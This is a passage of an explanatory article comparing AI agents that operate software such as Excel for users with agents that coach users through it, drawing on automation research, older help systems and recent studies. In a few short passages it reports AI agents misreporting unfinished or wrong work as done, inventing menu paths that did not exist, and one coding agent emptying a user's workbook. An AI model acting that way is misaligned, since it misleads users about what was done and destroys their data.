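# AI agents that teach people to use complicated software, compared with agents that operate it for them

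## What it means for an agent to guide rather than act

Feature-rich software, such as Photoshop, Excel and Blender, has so many functions that most users know only a few. Someone who gets stuck can read the manual, watch a video, ask a colleague or, now, ask an AI agent. A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen and operates programs by clicking, typing or calling their functions. It typically runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot.

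In acting mode, an agent carries out the task in the software and the user receives the result. In guiding mode, also called tutorial mode, the agent tells or shows the user what to do and the user performs the steps. Often one product offers both modes, as Adobe's assistant for Photoshop does. The finished file may look the same either way, but the modes differ in what the user practises and in who is in a position to notice a mistake. Guiding usually takes more effort from the user, so somebody has to decide whether those differences are worth it.

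### One task in both modes

For example, a user might have a stock list in Excel, with product names in column A and quantities in column C. Row 1 holds headings, the quantities run from row 2 to row 200, and row 201 holds their total. The user wants to colour every quantity above 40. Excel's conditional formatting feature colours cells that meet a condition. Someone who knows the feature can do this in a few seconds, but someone who has never heard of it may well colour the cells by hand.

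In acting mode, the user types the request and waits. The agent reads the sheet and decides what the request left open. It chooses a colour, and whether to colour the cells once or set up a rule that updates them as the stock changes. It also decides whether the total in row 201 counts as a quantity (a sensible agent leaves it out). It then works through the menus, or writes the rule into the file by code, and reports that it has finished. The user decided what to ask for and clicked nothing in Excel. They still have to decide whether to accept the result, and if they are in a hurry they can do so without looking at it.

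In its simplest form, guiding starts the same way as acting, with the agent reading the sheet and settling the same questions. The agent then tells the user to click C2 and drag down to C200, then click the Home tab, Conditional Formatting, Highlight Cells Rules and Greater Than. The user follows each instruction as it arrives, types 40 in the box, picks the light red fill and presses OK. The user made every click where the agent said to, and may never have noticed that the selection stopped one row short of the total, or known why. Guidance that gives the next action without the reason is direct instruction.

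Coaching is guidance that also explains, diagnoses mistakes and asks questions, so that the user can later work alone. A coaching agent might first ask whether the colours should change when the stock does. If the user says yes, the agent explains that this requires a rule, shows where Excel keeps such rules, and lets the user pick the cells. Suppose the user clicks the letter at the top of column C, which selects the whole column. The total turns red, and so does the heading, since Excel treats any text as greater than any number. The agent could name the fix, but a better coach would probably ask which cells the rule is testing and wait for an answer. This takes a few minutes longer, and the user makes two or three of the choices, including the wrong one.

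### Which part of the work the agent takes over

Research on automation offers a better measure of how much an agent has taken over than who controls the mouse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work that a machine can take from a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that the decision matters because automation changes what the person does as well as taking over some of it.

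The stages fit the spreadsheet without much forcing.

| Stage | Acting mode | Direct instruction | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information: what column C holds and where it ends | Agent | Agent | Agent and user |
| Analysing it: which cells count as quantities, and whether they will change | Agent | Agent | Agent and user |
| Choosing an action: a "greater than 40" rule on C2 to C200 | Agent | Agent | User in part, with hints |
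| Carrying it out: the menus, the typing, the OK button | Agent | User | User |

Acting mode and direct instruction differ only in the last row. A guide that dictates every click automates the choice as fully as an agent that acts, and leaves the user only the execution, which is probably the stage with the least to learn. The user still goes through the menus once and may remember some of the route. They also see the sheet between clicks, which gives them chances to object that they wouldn't have if they received a finished file. Coaching gives the user part of the choice, along with some of the analysis behind it. The agent can adjust how much it gives them by asking more or fewer questions.

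### Operating skill and judging skill

Operating skill is the ability to carry out a task in the software without help. Judging skill is the ability to tell whether a result is right, whoever produced it. A person can easily have one without the other.

Suppose one quantity came into the sheet from another program as text, so cell C57 shows 12 but Excel doesn't treat it as a number. Excel ranks text above numbers, so the rule colours the cell red. A warehouse manager who has never opened the Conditional Formatting menu can see that this is wrong by looking down the column with the request in mind, while a colleague who sets up such rules every day will miss it if they press OK without looking.

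Other errors are harder to judge without knowing how the program works. In Excel, cells coloured by hand look the same as cells coloured by a rule until the stock figures change and the hand-coloured cells keep their old colours. Only a user who knows that Excel offers both methods will think to ask which one the agent used. Judging an agent's work therefore depends on some knowledge of the software, though perhaps not on the ability to find the right menu.

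In acting mode, the user needs no skill in operating the software but must be able to judge the result, because inspecting it is the only job left. Guiding mode gives the user some practice in operating the software, but completing a task with a guide does not show that the user has any skill. Showing that requires a later test without assistance.

### Forms between the two modes

Many forms of assistance combine guiding and acting. An agent can do the trivial steps itself and guide the user through the rest, as the research prototype GuidedCopilot does. It can demonstrate a task on one column and have the user repeat it on the next. It can also do the task itself but ask for the user's approval before anything it cannot undo. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out principles for combining automated services with the user's direct control of the program.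 Its test case was LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings.

*How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) proposes six GUI Agent Autonomy Levels, based on the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the windows, menus and buttons that a user sees. At Level 0, a person works alone. At Level 1, the agent offers hints but never touches the interface. At Level 2, it performs single steps on command, such as opening an app or clicking a login button.

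From Level 3 upwards, the user hands over whole tasks. A Level 3 agent sets an alarm for every weekday and stops to ask if the phone requires an unexpected permission. A Level 4 agent takes the latest sales data from a customer database, charts it in Excel and emails the chart to the boss, pausing only for something like a login. Level 5 is still a goal. An agent at that level, told to handle a new employee's arrival, would create the accounts, fill in the payroll forms and book the meetings.

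On this scale, guiding mode is Level 1, and acting mode fully begins at Level 3. That order makes sense for permissions and security, since an agent that never touches the interface cannot delete anything. But near the bottom of the scale, the order doesn't match how much the user still does. A Level 2 user who tells the agent to select C2 to C200, open Conditional Formatting and choose Greater Than has to know the whole procedure and hands over only the mouse work. A Level 1 user who follows dictated clicks does just the mouse work. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, these are opposite arrangements, and the Level 1 agent takes over more of the user's thinking despite its lower ranking.

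Feng and Chen's Level 1 examples are modest, such as Gmail's suggested phrasings and the pop-up tips in a new app, so they may not have had in mind a guide that has already solved the entire task. But any single scale has this problem. Critics made much the same complaint about Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, a well-known older scale, arguing that a single line from manual to automatic can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control.

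### Help systems before language models

Software that coaches its users is more than thirty years old. *A framework for Proactive Interactive Adaptive Computer Help* (Selker, 1992) described COACH, a program that watched people as they wrote code in the programming language Lisp. COACH kept one model of the language and another of the person's proficiency. It adapted its help as the person progressed and offered it before anyone asked. Selker also built a version for Unix commands. A study found that the adaptive help improved users' confidence and productivity. Neither quite measures learning, since help on the screen can make a person more productive without improving how well they work once it is gone.

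In 1994, Apple built a system for guiding users, called Apple Guide, into the Macintosh. An earlier Apple help system could explain what an item on the screen was. Apple Guide was meant to help with what Apple phrased as "How do I accomplish this task?" It showed instructions in small panels that floated above the program, so the user could read a step and carry it out in the same place. When a step involved a particular button or menu, the system drew a "coachmark" on the actual item in the program, such as a red circle around it or a green X where the user should type.

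Powers explains in *Giving Users Help with Apple Guide* that, in tests, marks on the screen worked much better than drawings of the controls inside the help text, because users tended to click on the drawings. Apple's *Designing Coachmarks* warns help writers to mark only items whose location they can verify, because otherwise the circle may land at a random spot. Tying an instruction to what is on the user's screen at that moment is called grounding.

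Apple Guide was also an early mix of guiding and acting. It could check the state of the machine, skip the panel about opening a folder if the folder was already open, and show a remedy if the user had got the previous step wrong. It could also perform a step itself when the user failed to, or demonstrate a whole sequence. But help writers had to script each of these branches in advance, and few developers did.

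Microsoft focused on working out what the user wanted. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013), in *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 paper that went online years later, describe a prototype for Excel that estimated which of about 40 problems a user might be having. It based its estimates on behaviour such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly, or undoing an action immediately. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a kind of volume control, a small window offered help. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared. The prototype also stored a profile of the tasks the user had completed and suggested topics to read about at the end of a session.

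The team had first tried the job with human experts, who sat in a separate room, watched the screens of Excel users and typed advice to them without knowing what tasks the users had. Even the experts were often unsure what a user was trying to do, and their bad guesses caused problems because users took the advice seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. Users would start trying out the features it mentioned, which convinced the expert that the guess had been right, and the expert would then give more advice based on the same mistake. Over time the experts learned to offer less advice, to make it conditional ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and to break it into small steps.

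The resulting product, the Office Assistant, shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. It covered thousands of possible goals per program but had lost most of the features that might have made it a coach. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about the user's competence, and gave its inferred help only when the user asked. Without a record of what the user can already do, a helper has little basis for fading, which means withdrawing help step by step as the learner improves.

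*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records a public debate about whether software should act for people at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for interfaces in which users act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He said that people who can see and control what happens can also take responsibility for it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory replied that computers were becoming more complex, their users less trained and their tasks more numerous, and that past a certain load people have to delegate.

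Maes also addressed the criticism that agents make their users dumb, and agreed that it was true to some extent. People who never fix their own cars do not learn how, but Maes saw no harm in that as long as a mechanic is always available, because it leaves time to learn other things. This is still about the best short case for acting mode. It depends on help staying available and on the customer being able to tell whether the job was done "in a more-or-less satisfactory way".

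Shneiderman came across a small example of the second condition by accident. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they spoke, Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and most of the slides came back blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, and Wexelblat, who did not know this, had been pointing that area at a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that using an agent well takes some knowledge. Wexelblat needed to know what the camera was aiming at, more than how to focus a lens by hand, and he had no way to check until the film came back.

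By the end, the two had moved closer in their views. Maes insisted that agents complement a good interface and that users must understand them and be able to bypass them. The two hardly discussed agents that teach.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Maes had kept to tasks where mistakes do little harm, believing that agents that always do the right thing would be very hard to build. Agents now come close on routine office work. The nearest evidence to the colouring task is Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a benchmarking company's report on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Agents do less well on longer jobs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0,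 a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises further improvement in computer use. Whole pieces of professional work are harder still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. For something like the stock list, though, doubt about the agent's ability is no longer much of a reason to prefer guiding mode. The user's judgement still matters, because the agents' few errors in the office tasks were mostly misread values, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. Artificial Analysis also found that the top models scored slightly higher with code tools in place of the browser, at a half to a third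 of the cost, but an agent that works through code leaves no clicks for the user to watch.

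## How a guiding agent works, step by step

Like an acting agent, a guiding agent has to read the screen, work out what the user wants and find a procedure that achieves it. An acting agent then sends each click to the program itself, while a guiding agent has to get the user to make it. After that, the guiding agent has the harder job, because the user controls what happens next and the agent may not see it.

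Acting agents and guiding agents work from different information. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes an acting agent for specialised software. Before each action, its model receives a screenshot, documentation, the commands the agent has already run with their output, and the accessibility tree, which is the list of buttons, menus and fields that a computer keeps for screen readers and similar tools. The model judges each command by comparing screenshots from before and after it. If the quantities in the stock list fail to turn red, this agent has an exact record of what it did. A guiding agent has a record only of its instructions, so it must infer what the person did. It also needs to estimate what the person knows to decide how much to explain.

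The guide's loop has eight stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the screen | Screenshot, accessibility data, recent keystrokes and clicks | The current state of the program |
| Infer the goal | That state, the user's question, the conversation so far | A task specific enough to carry out |
| Get the procedure | The task, help documents, records of earlier runs | A list of steps, or only the next one |
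| Find the control | The next step and the current screen | The name or position of a button, menu or cell |
| Point to it | That name or position | Words, speech or a mark on the screen |
| Wait | The user's next action or request for help | A signal to look at the screen again |
| Check the step | The new screen, and whatever the user pressed | A judgement on whether the user did it |
| Repair or move on | That judgement, and the place where the user stopped | A corrected instruction or the next one |

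### Reading the screen

*From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, a guide for blind people who use a screen reader. A screen reader speaks what is on the screen and lets the user work from the keyboard. AskEase runs as an add-on to the screen reader NVDA and uses OpenAI's GPT-5. When the user asks a question, AskEase takes a screenshot and draws a red border around whatever has the keyboard focus. From NVDA it gets the program's name and version, and the name, type and shortcut of the focused element. It also logs the keys the user presses and the words NVDA speaks in reply.

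*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Chen and Mu, 2025) presents AgeMate, which does much the same for older smartphone users. It combines a screenshot with the phone's own description of the page, and puts a numbered label on each element so that the model can refer to a button by number.

Spreadsheets are hard to read from a screenshot because the cells are small and look alike. When one AskEase participant, P3, was trying to calculate ages in Excel, AskEase gave a formula that pointed to the wrong cell. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the size of the cells and the low resolution of the screenshot. In the stock list, an agent could make the same kind of mistake by placing the last quantity in row 201, which would lead to the total being coloured. Other relevant facts don't appear on the screen at all. AskEase told another participant, P2, to press Ctrl+1 for Excel's formatting settings,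 but a different program on P2's computer was already using that shortcut.

To read the screen, AgeMate uploads screenshots to a public model service. Chen and Mu acknowledge that these screenshots may contain private information.

### Inferring the goal and getting a procedure

AskEase helps only on request, so it infers the user's goal mostly from their question. But people who don't know a program often don't know how to ask about it. P10 wanted a column of ID numbers to show seven digits, with zeros in front where needed. She called the column "rows of numbers" and asked how to make them "start with 0", which AskEase took to mean adding one zero to each. Chen and colleagues had instructed the model to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but evidently it didn't treat this one as ambiguous. Similarly, if a stock-list user asks to "make the big numbers red", the guide has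 to ask or guess what counts as big and whether the colours should update.

A guide that offers help unprompted has much less information about what the user needs. Someone who keeps pressing Undo may be lost or may be comparing two versions. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models silent screen recordings of novices using programs such as Excel and Photoshop. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, picked the user's state correctly from nine options 44.6% of the time. The models' most common mistake was to classify users who were frustrated or looking for the cause of a problem as working confidently or exploring. All eight got much better at choosing suitable help once the researchers told them the user's state and aim. This suggests that the models had more trouble understanding the user than the software, though being told the aim also makes a multiple-choice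 question easier.

Once it has a goal, the guide can generate a procedure from what its model learned in training, or look one up. AskEase looks it up in official documentation that the team collected by hand for 14 applications and cut into short passages. Novices rarely use the manual's vocabulary. For example, someone who has never heard of conditional formatting will ask about colouring cells. So a smaller model writes five paraphrases of every passage in each supported language, and the search compares the question with those as well. GPT-5 then turns the best matches into a numbered list, with one keyboard action per item.

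The documentation is incomplete, and the model sometimes makes up what is missing. When the team asked how to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting, AskEase gave menu paths that didn't exist and shortcuts that were wrong. An agent that operates the software will usually discover that a menu doesn't exist when it tries to open it, but a guiding agent gives the wrong instructions to a person, who may well assume that the mistake is theirs.

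AskEase writes the whole list of steps at once, while AgeMate works out one step at a time from a new screenshot. A full list lets the user read ahead and see roughly what the procedure involves, but it becomes outdated as soon as the program does something unexpected. Single steps fit the current screen, but the user has to wait for each one, and AgeMate takes about 20 seconds between actions. AskEase takes about 10 seconds to answer a question and costs half a US cent each time, but the user can then move through the steps without waiting.

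### Finding the control and pointing to it

The instruction "Open Conditional Formatting" is enough for a user who can find the Home tab. For other users, the guiding agent has to locate the button, either by its name in the accessibility data or by its position in the screenshot.

Clicky, an assistant for the Mac, works from a screenshot. In *Hi, this is Clicky*, its developer, Farza, describes it as an AI teacher that lives "next to your cursor". The user holds down a key combination and speaks. The app sends the transcript and screenshot to Anthropic's Claude and reads the reply aloud. When the reply concerns something on the screen, Claude can end it with a tag that gives the item's horizontal and vertical coordinates, a label and the monitor number. According to *Point and Talk*, the app then removes the tag, and a blue triangle flies in an arc to those coordinates. The triangle moves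 inside a transparent window that covers the whole screen, while the user's own cursor keeps working underneath.

This design works on top of any program without help from the program's developer, but the triangle isn't linked to the buttons beneath it. In Excel, Format as Table is next to Conditional Formatting, and if Claude's coordinates are slightly off, the triangle will land on the wrong button without any sign of the error. Apple warned its help writers in the 1990s to mark only items whose location they could verify, and the design Farza outlines has no such check. The code is still public, but Farza has kept new development private since 27 April 2026, so the current app may work differently.

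In 2025, Microsoft added a feature called Highlights to its Copilot assistant on Windows to show users where to click. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced the first test version in May, as part of Copilot Vision, which lets Copilot see the user's screen. The same update let Vision look at two apps at once, but Highlights worked only when the user shared one. In June, Microsoft's *Copilot Vision on Windows with Highlights now available in US* (2025) announced its release to American users, who could use it by saying "show me how". As of November 2026, Microsoft offers Vision to people with a paid Copilot licence at work or a Microsoft 365 subscription at home, and only during a voice conversation. According to Microsoft's support page, Copilot "might highlight parts of the screen", but it won't click, type or scroll. Microsoft began moving users to a merged Copilot app in August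 2026 and warns that some features may be missing for a while, so it is unclear which users get highlights today. Adobe's assistant highlights tools in Photoshop in a similar way.

A mark on the screen is no use to a blind user, so AskEase gives the element's name and type as the screen reader will speak them, and the keys that lead there. These instructions can still be ambiguous. One participant, P4, couldn't tell whether "Alt+H, N" meant pressing the keys together or one after another.

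### Waiting and checking the step

AgeMate is the clearest example of how similar guiding and operating are, because its two modes share the same code until the moment of action. In each round, the model describes the screen, reasons about the next step and names an action, such as a tap on a particular element. In Auto-Execute Mode, the app performs the tap. In Tutorial Mode, it pauses and shows a box that describes the action and where to perform it. At each step, the user can press Confirm and do it by hand, or press Auto-Execute to have the app do it.

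While it waits, AgeMate monitors where the user touches the screen. If a tap lands too far from the target, the app ignores it and flashes the box red. A user who thinks the app is wrong can press a third button, Insist, and carry on. This is the only automatic check on the user's own action in any of these systems, and it is crude. When the model has picked the wrong target, the app blocks the correct tap, and an older person who asked for help needs some confidence to press Insist. Chen and Mu report no user study, so nobody knows how many users would press it.

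The method would also work poorly in Excel, which usually offers several ways to do the same thing. A user might select the quantities by dragging, by clicking C2 and then Shift-clicking C200, or by typing the range into the box beside the formula bar. A check on click position would reject two of the three. A better check would accept any way of selecting C2 to C200. The acting agent in *OS-Wizard* does judge results. But when it has an instruction to check against, it counts anything short of the finished goal as a failure, whereas a guide has to recognise a half-finished task as on track.

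AskEase leaves the checking to the user. It hides its window, returns the focus to the program, and lets the user move through the list with two shortcuts, Previous Step and Next Step. Users who are unsure can ask for a description of the screen or type a question, as P10 did with "Is my current operation correct?" Clicky takes a screenshot only when the user presses the keys, so it cannot detect a wrong click made between screenshots. With either system, a stock-list user who selected all of column C could go through every remaining step and discover the mistake only when the heading turned red.

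### Repairing a step that failed

When something goes wrong, an AskEase user presses one shortcut, called Adaptive Support, and doesn't have to explain the problem. AskEase treats the step the user was last reading, which Chen and colleagues call the stalled step, as the source of the trouble. It sends that step to the model with a new screenshot, the chat history and the log of keystrokes and speech. The model can use the log to determine whether the user pressed the wrong keys or pressed the right ones to no effect. It can also find places where the screen reader uses a different name from the one in the instructions.

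Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants page numbers at the bottom left of a Word document. The screen reader announces the available styles by number but doesn't indicate which one is on the left. Adaptive Support identifies the correct style from the screen.

A test without outside participants suggests that the system depends heavily on this stage. Two of the researchers, both beginners with NVDA, switched off their displays and tried to complete 45 tasks in 12 applications by following AskEase's instructions. The first set of instructions was enough for 18 tasks. Another 25 succeeded after one to three rounds of Adaptive Support, for a total of 43, or 95.6% (the paper prints 96.6%). One of the two failures was drawing a red circle in Paint, which requires dragging a mouse. A guide that gave its instructions only once would therefore have failed on more than half of the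 tasks. However, the researchers had built the system and presumably had a good sense of when to ask for more help.

The agent is still guessing which step the user is stuck on. A user who presses the shortcut at "type 40" may have gone wrong two steps earlier by selecting the whole column. The log would probably show the mistake if it went back far enough, but AskEase cuts long logs to fit the model's limits.

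Repair also depends on what the user already knows, but the systems do little to adapt to this. AgeMate lets the user choose from three levels of detail. The fullest describes the screen, gives the reasoning and names the action. The middle one drops the description, and the briefest gives only the action, which is direct instruction. AskEase gives everyone the same style of answer. P4 needed more explanation of the shortcuts, while P8 wanted to see every possible solution because "a more comprehensive view helps me learn better". Chen and colleagues suggest that future versions could adapt to the user's history. COACH kept a model of its user's proficiency in 1992, but neither AskEase nor AgeMate has an equivalent. Copilot would have trouble building one from the screens it processes, since Microsoft says it doesn't reuse screens from earlier conversations.

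### The AskEase study

Chen and colleagues then tested AskEase with 12 blind people aged 21 to 44, including three massage therapists, a piano tuner and a developer. Each participant worked at home in either Word or Excel on tasks likely to be new to them, such as counting the people of each gender in a table. They did two tasks with AskEase and two of similar difficulty with whatever they would normally use. The researchers varied the order, allowed 20 minutes for each pair of tasks, and counted only the tasks finished correctly in that time.

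With AskEase, the 12 participants completed an average of 1.5 of the two tasks, compared with 0.5 with their usual tools. Everyone completed at least one task with AskEase. Without it, eight completed none and three gave up early. Nine people did better with AskEase, two did equally well and one did worse. Participants also rated their effort, frustration and physical demand 1.25 to 1.6 points lower with AskEase on a seven-point scale.

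Participants asked 63 questions in total, of which 24 were about a whole task, 27 about a single step, seven about whether things were going right and five about why something had failed. On average, each person also called Adaptive Support about twice, pressed Next Step 29 times and pressed Previous Step 20 times, so they were evidently going back over the instructions a good deal.

The size of AskEase's advantage partly depends on what it was compared with. Eight participants used a chat assistant as their usual tool and three searched the web, and most of the instructions they got were written for people who can see a mouse pointer. Only two participants mentioned their screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. P5 forgot to name the program and received directions for three or four different text editors. AskEase supplies these details automatically, and much of its benefit may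 come from this first stage of the loop, but the study can't separate that from the benefit of the shortcuts or of Adaptive Support.

The study also didn't test whether participants could do the task unaided afterwards, so we don't know whether P10 was right to say that after one guided run "I will be able to solve it myself".

P2, the developer, whose usual tool was an acting agent, was the only person who did worse with AskEase. P2 gave the Excel tasks to Qwen Code, a coding agent that carried them out by writing Python, and never opened Excel. The agent turned the workbook into an empty file, and P2 had to duplicate the file by hand before continuing. Even so, P2 finished both tasks in 7 minutes and 55 seconds, the fastest time in the study. With AskEase, P2 completed one task in 20 minutes.

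Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to keep step-by-step guidance, because users must be able to step in when automation fails. The case supports acting mode at least as well, since the agent destroyed a file and still finished more than six minutes faster than every guided participant. But P2's success depended on recovering from the error. P2 was one of two participants with a lot of experience of AI tools, and the other ten might have been stuck at that point. An empty file is also about the easiest error to notice. If the agent had counted the wrong column, P2 would have been less likely to catch it, having never opened the workbook in Excel.

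### Turning an agent's run into a tutorial

The guides described so far give instructions that nobody has tried on the task at hand. An agent can also do the task first and then write up what worked. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for Excel at Microsoft, described in *From Task to Tutorial*. They started from 1,559 tasks people want to do in Excel, taken from Bing searches, community websites and Office's help pages.

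A search query comes without a spreadsheet and is usually vague, so the system first picks a suitable sample workbook and makes the request specific. "Add a title", for example, becomes an instruction to add a particular title to the table in A1 to G3. Then an agent called ExeAgent carries out the task. At every step it saves a screenshot, its reasoning, the action and where on the screen the action happened.

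ExeAgent uses accessibility data as well as screenshots, partly because Excel's cells are easy to confuse and partly to produce instructions that readers can follow. A recorded click on the File menu can go straight into a tutorial, but a learner couldn't use a pair of coordinates. For delicate operations, the agent calls Excel's functions directly, which is more reliable than clicking. The system then reconstructs the clicks that would have had the same effect. This is sensible because few readers want to learn the function call, but the tutorial therefore contains some steps that the agent never performed in that form.

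After the run, GPT-4.1 judges whether the task succeeded, and the system discards failed runs. Next it removes repeated steps, draws a red box around each place to click, and has a model write a title and an explanation for every step. The result is an illustrated document and a narrated video.

In its best configuration, ExeAgent completed 39.58% of the tasks, compared with 31.11% for the best competing agent. Both used models from 2025, and today's agents would presumably complete far more. If the judge catches a failed run, the run wastes some money but produces no tutorial. In a trial on 200 runs, the judge's verdicts matched those of human evaluators 90.5% of the time, so some faulty tutorials probably get through.

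Ten people with varying experience of Excel rated 300 of the tutorials, half of them documents and half videos, at about 4.5 out of 5 on average. Ratings for correctness and clarity were higher than those for satisfaction. They also compared 20 of the tasks with tutorials by human experts. They liked that the generated tutorials had a picture for every step, and thought the experts had assumed too much. For example, the generated tutorial for adding a tool to Excel's Quick Access Toolbar has seven steps. Expert versions often merged the first six into three and left out the last, which confirms the change. However, the participants wished the generated tutorials had included some of the experts' background on when a feature is useful.

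Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the tutorials, and they describe its scores as consistent with the human ones. But the correlations on individual measures ran from 0.13 to 0.44, too weak to predict which tutorials people would prefer. The human scores are opinions too. "Task completion" is a rating of how smoothly users could finish the task, and the paper doesn't report how many finished it, either with the tutorial or afterwards without it.

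Generating a tutorial with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.28 and took four and a half minutes, while Excel experts needed around two and a half hours for each one. Microsoft used the system to produce about 1,400 Excel help articles in three weeks, and Xie and colleagues report that users engaged with these 9% more than with earlier articles written by people. They take this as a sign that the articles are useful, but readers may also spend more time on an article because it has more steps.

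A tutorial made in advance covers only the middle of the guiding loop. It isn't based on the reader's own workbook, so someone with the stock list has to change the sample ranges to C2 to C200 and notice the total in row 201 without help. A live guide could avoid this problem by first doing the task on a copy of the user's file. Before the user started, it would then have a tested procedure, a picture of how the sheet should look after each step to check the user's progress against, and the finished spreadsheet.

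## How well current models coach people

Even a guide with a tested procedure has to teach it to someone who doesn't know the program. In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied how well human experts and AI models do this. They recorded experts teaching novices, asked six models what they would have said at the same points, and then had one of the models teach people live.

### How human experts coach

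The team paired 20 experts with 20 novices, four pairs for each of five programs: Excel, the design tool Figma, the 3D program Blender, the CAD package Onshape and the music program FL Studio. On average, the experts had used their program for nine years and coached for nearly five. The novices were students with at most a year's experience of their program. Each pair spent about three hours on a video call. The novice operated the program while the expert talked, drew on the novice's screen or occasionally took remote control. The 72 sessions covered 18 tasks and produced 28.1 hours of recordings and 22,752 turns of conversation.

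In every session, the novice spent up to 15 minutes on a test task alone, did a tutorial with the coach, and then tried the test task again. The test required the same skills as the tutorial, but the novice had to make something different. In Blender, for instance, novices modelled a doughnut in the tutorial and a caramel apple in the test. On the second attempt, the coach could give one hint to a novice who had been stuck for three minutes, but the novice otherwise worked without help.

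The researchers compared coaching styles by sorting what the coaches said into ten methods. These include direct instruction, since good coaches use it too. The examples below apply each method to the stock list.

| Method | What the coach does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Gives the next action | "Click Conditional Formatting." |
| Plan | Sets a subgoal without the exact action | "Let's select just the quantities first." |
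| Explanation | Explains a concept, a tool or a reason | "A rule will recolour the cells when the stock changes." |
| Tip | Passes on a technique that will be useful again | "Shift-click selects everything in between." |
| Confirmation | Tells the learner that something is right | "Yes, that's the range." |
| Diagnosis | Describes the learner's current state or identifies a problem | "The heading went red because you selected the whole column." |
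| Clarification | Asks about the learner's goal or confusion | "Do you want the colours to update?" |
| Reflection | Asks the learner to evaluate a result | "Does anything in that column look wrong to you?" |
| Articulation | Asks for the learner's reasoning or plan | "How would you leave out the total?" |
| Exploration | Invites the learner to experiment or choose | "Try a few of the colours." |

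Direct instruction made up 31% of the human coaching, explanation 20% and confirmation 17%. Plans and diagnoses made up 7% each, and the last four methods in the table made up another 7% combined. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.4 did most of the labelling. On a sample that people had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

A transcript in the published *DigitalCoach* dataset illustrates how an expert mixes the methods. The learner was drawing a potion bottle in Figma. The coach had watched the learner draw a bear in the earlier test and knew they could make basic shapes, so she let them build the bottle from a circle and two rectangles with hardly any instruction. She then explained that the parts of a real bottle are centred, told the learner to select all the shapes, and checked that they could see the alignment buttons before saying which one to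 click. When the shapes barely moved, she pointed out that they had already been nearly centred and recommended the same procedure for next time. She remembered that a shape similar to the liquid inside the bottle had caused trouble in the bear, so she took the learner through that part one click at a time.

### What models say at the same moments

To compare models with human coaches, the team took one complete session for each of the 18 tasks. At every point where the human coach had spoken, they gave a model the task description, the recent conversation and up to 30 seconds of the screen, and asked it for one sentence. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout.

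Direct instruction made up more than 45% of every model's coaching, compared with 30% for the human coaches in the same sessions. Explanations made up less than 12% of each model's coaching, compared with 20% for the humans, and tips made up less than 1%, compared with 6%. The two open models gave almost only instructions and plans. Claude and Gemini came closer to the human mix, while GPT-5.4 never used any of the four methods that draw the learner out. The models also used longer sentences than the human coaches and kept them long, while the humans used fewer words as a session went on.

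Telling the models about the other methods barely changed the mix they used. In a second prompt, the team defined all ten methods, gave examples and asked the model to choose the most suitable. They also stated that the learner should be able to solve similar problems alone later. On a scale where 0 means the same mix as the human coaches and 1 means no overlap, GPT-5.4 went from 0.64 to 0.59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.26 to 0.21. Qwen and Llama moved slightly further from the human mix.

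Chen, Ji and colleagues conclude that the models lack the capability to coach, rather than the awareness, and that closing the gap will probably take training. But another of their results suggests that the missing capability is fairly narrow. In a third prompt, they named the method that the human coach had used at that moment. Fifteen software experts compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's sentences with the human coach's at 100 moments. They ranked both the human's sentences and those Gemini wrote with this prompt above those it wrote with the basic prompt. They also rated Gemini's sentences about as relevant and correct as the human's. So Gemini could explain or diagnose when told to, and mostly had difficulty choosing when to do so. However, naming the method also gives the model a hint, since a request for a diagnosis implies that there may be something to diagnose.

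The models also made little use of the screen. GPT-4.1 scored how closely the content of each model's sentences matched the human coach's, on a scale up to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.4 with both the conversation and the screen, 41.9 with only the conversation, and 30.0 with only the screen. Claude scored higher without the screen (35.9) than with it (32.3). This test probably understates the screen's importance, because a human coach had already put the relevant parts of it into words. A model that coaches by itself has no such transcript.

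### The live test

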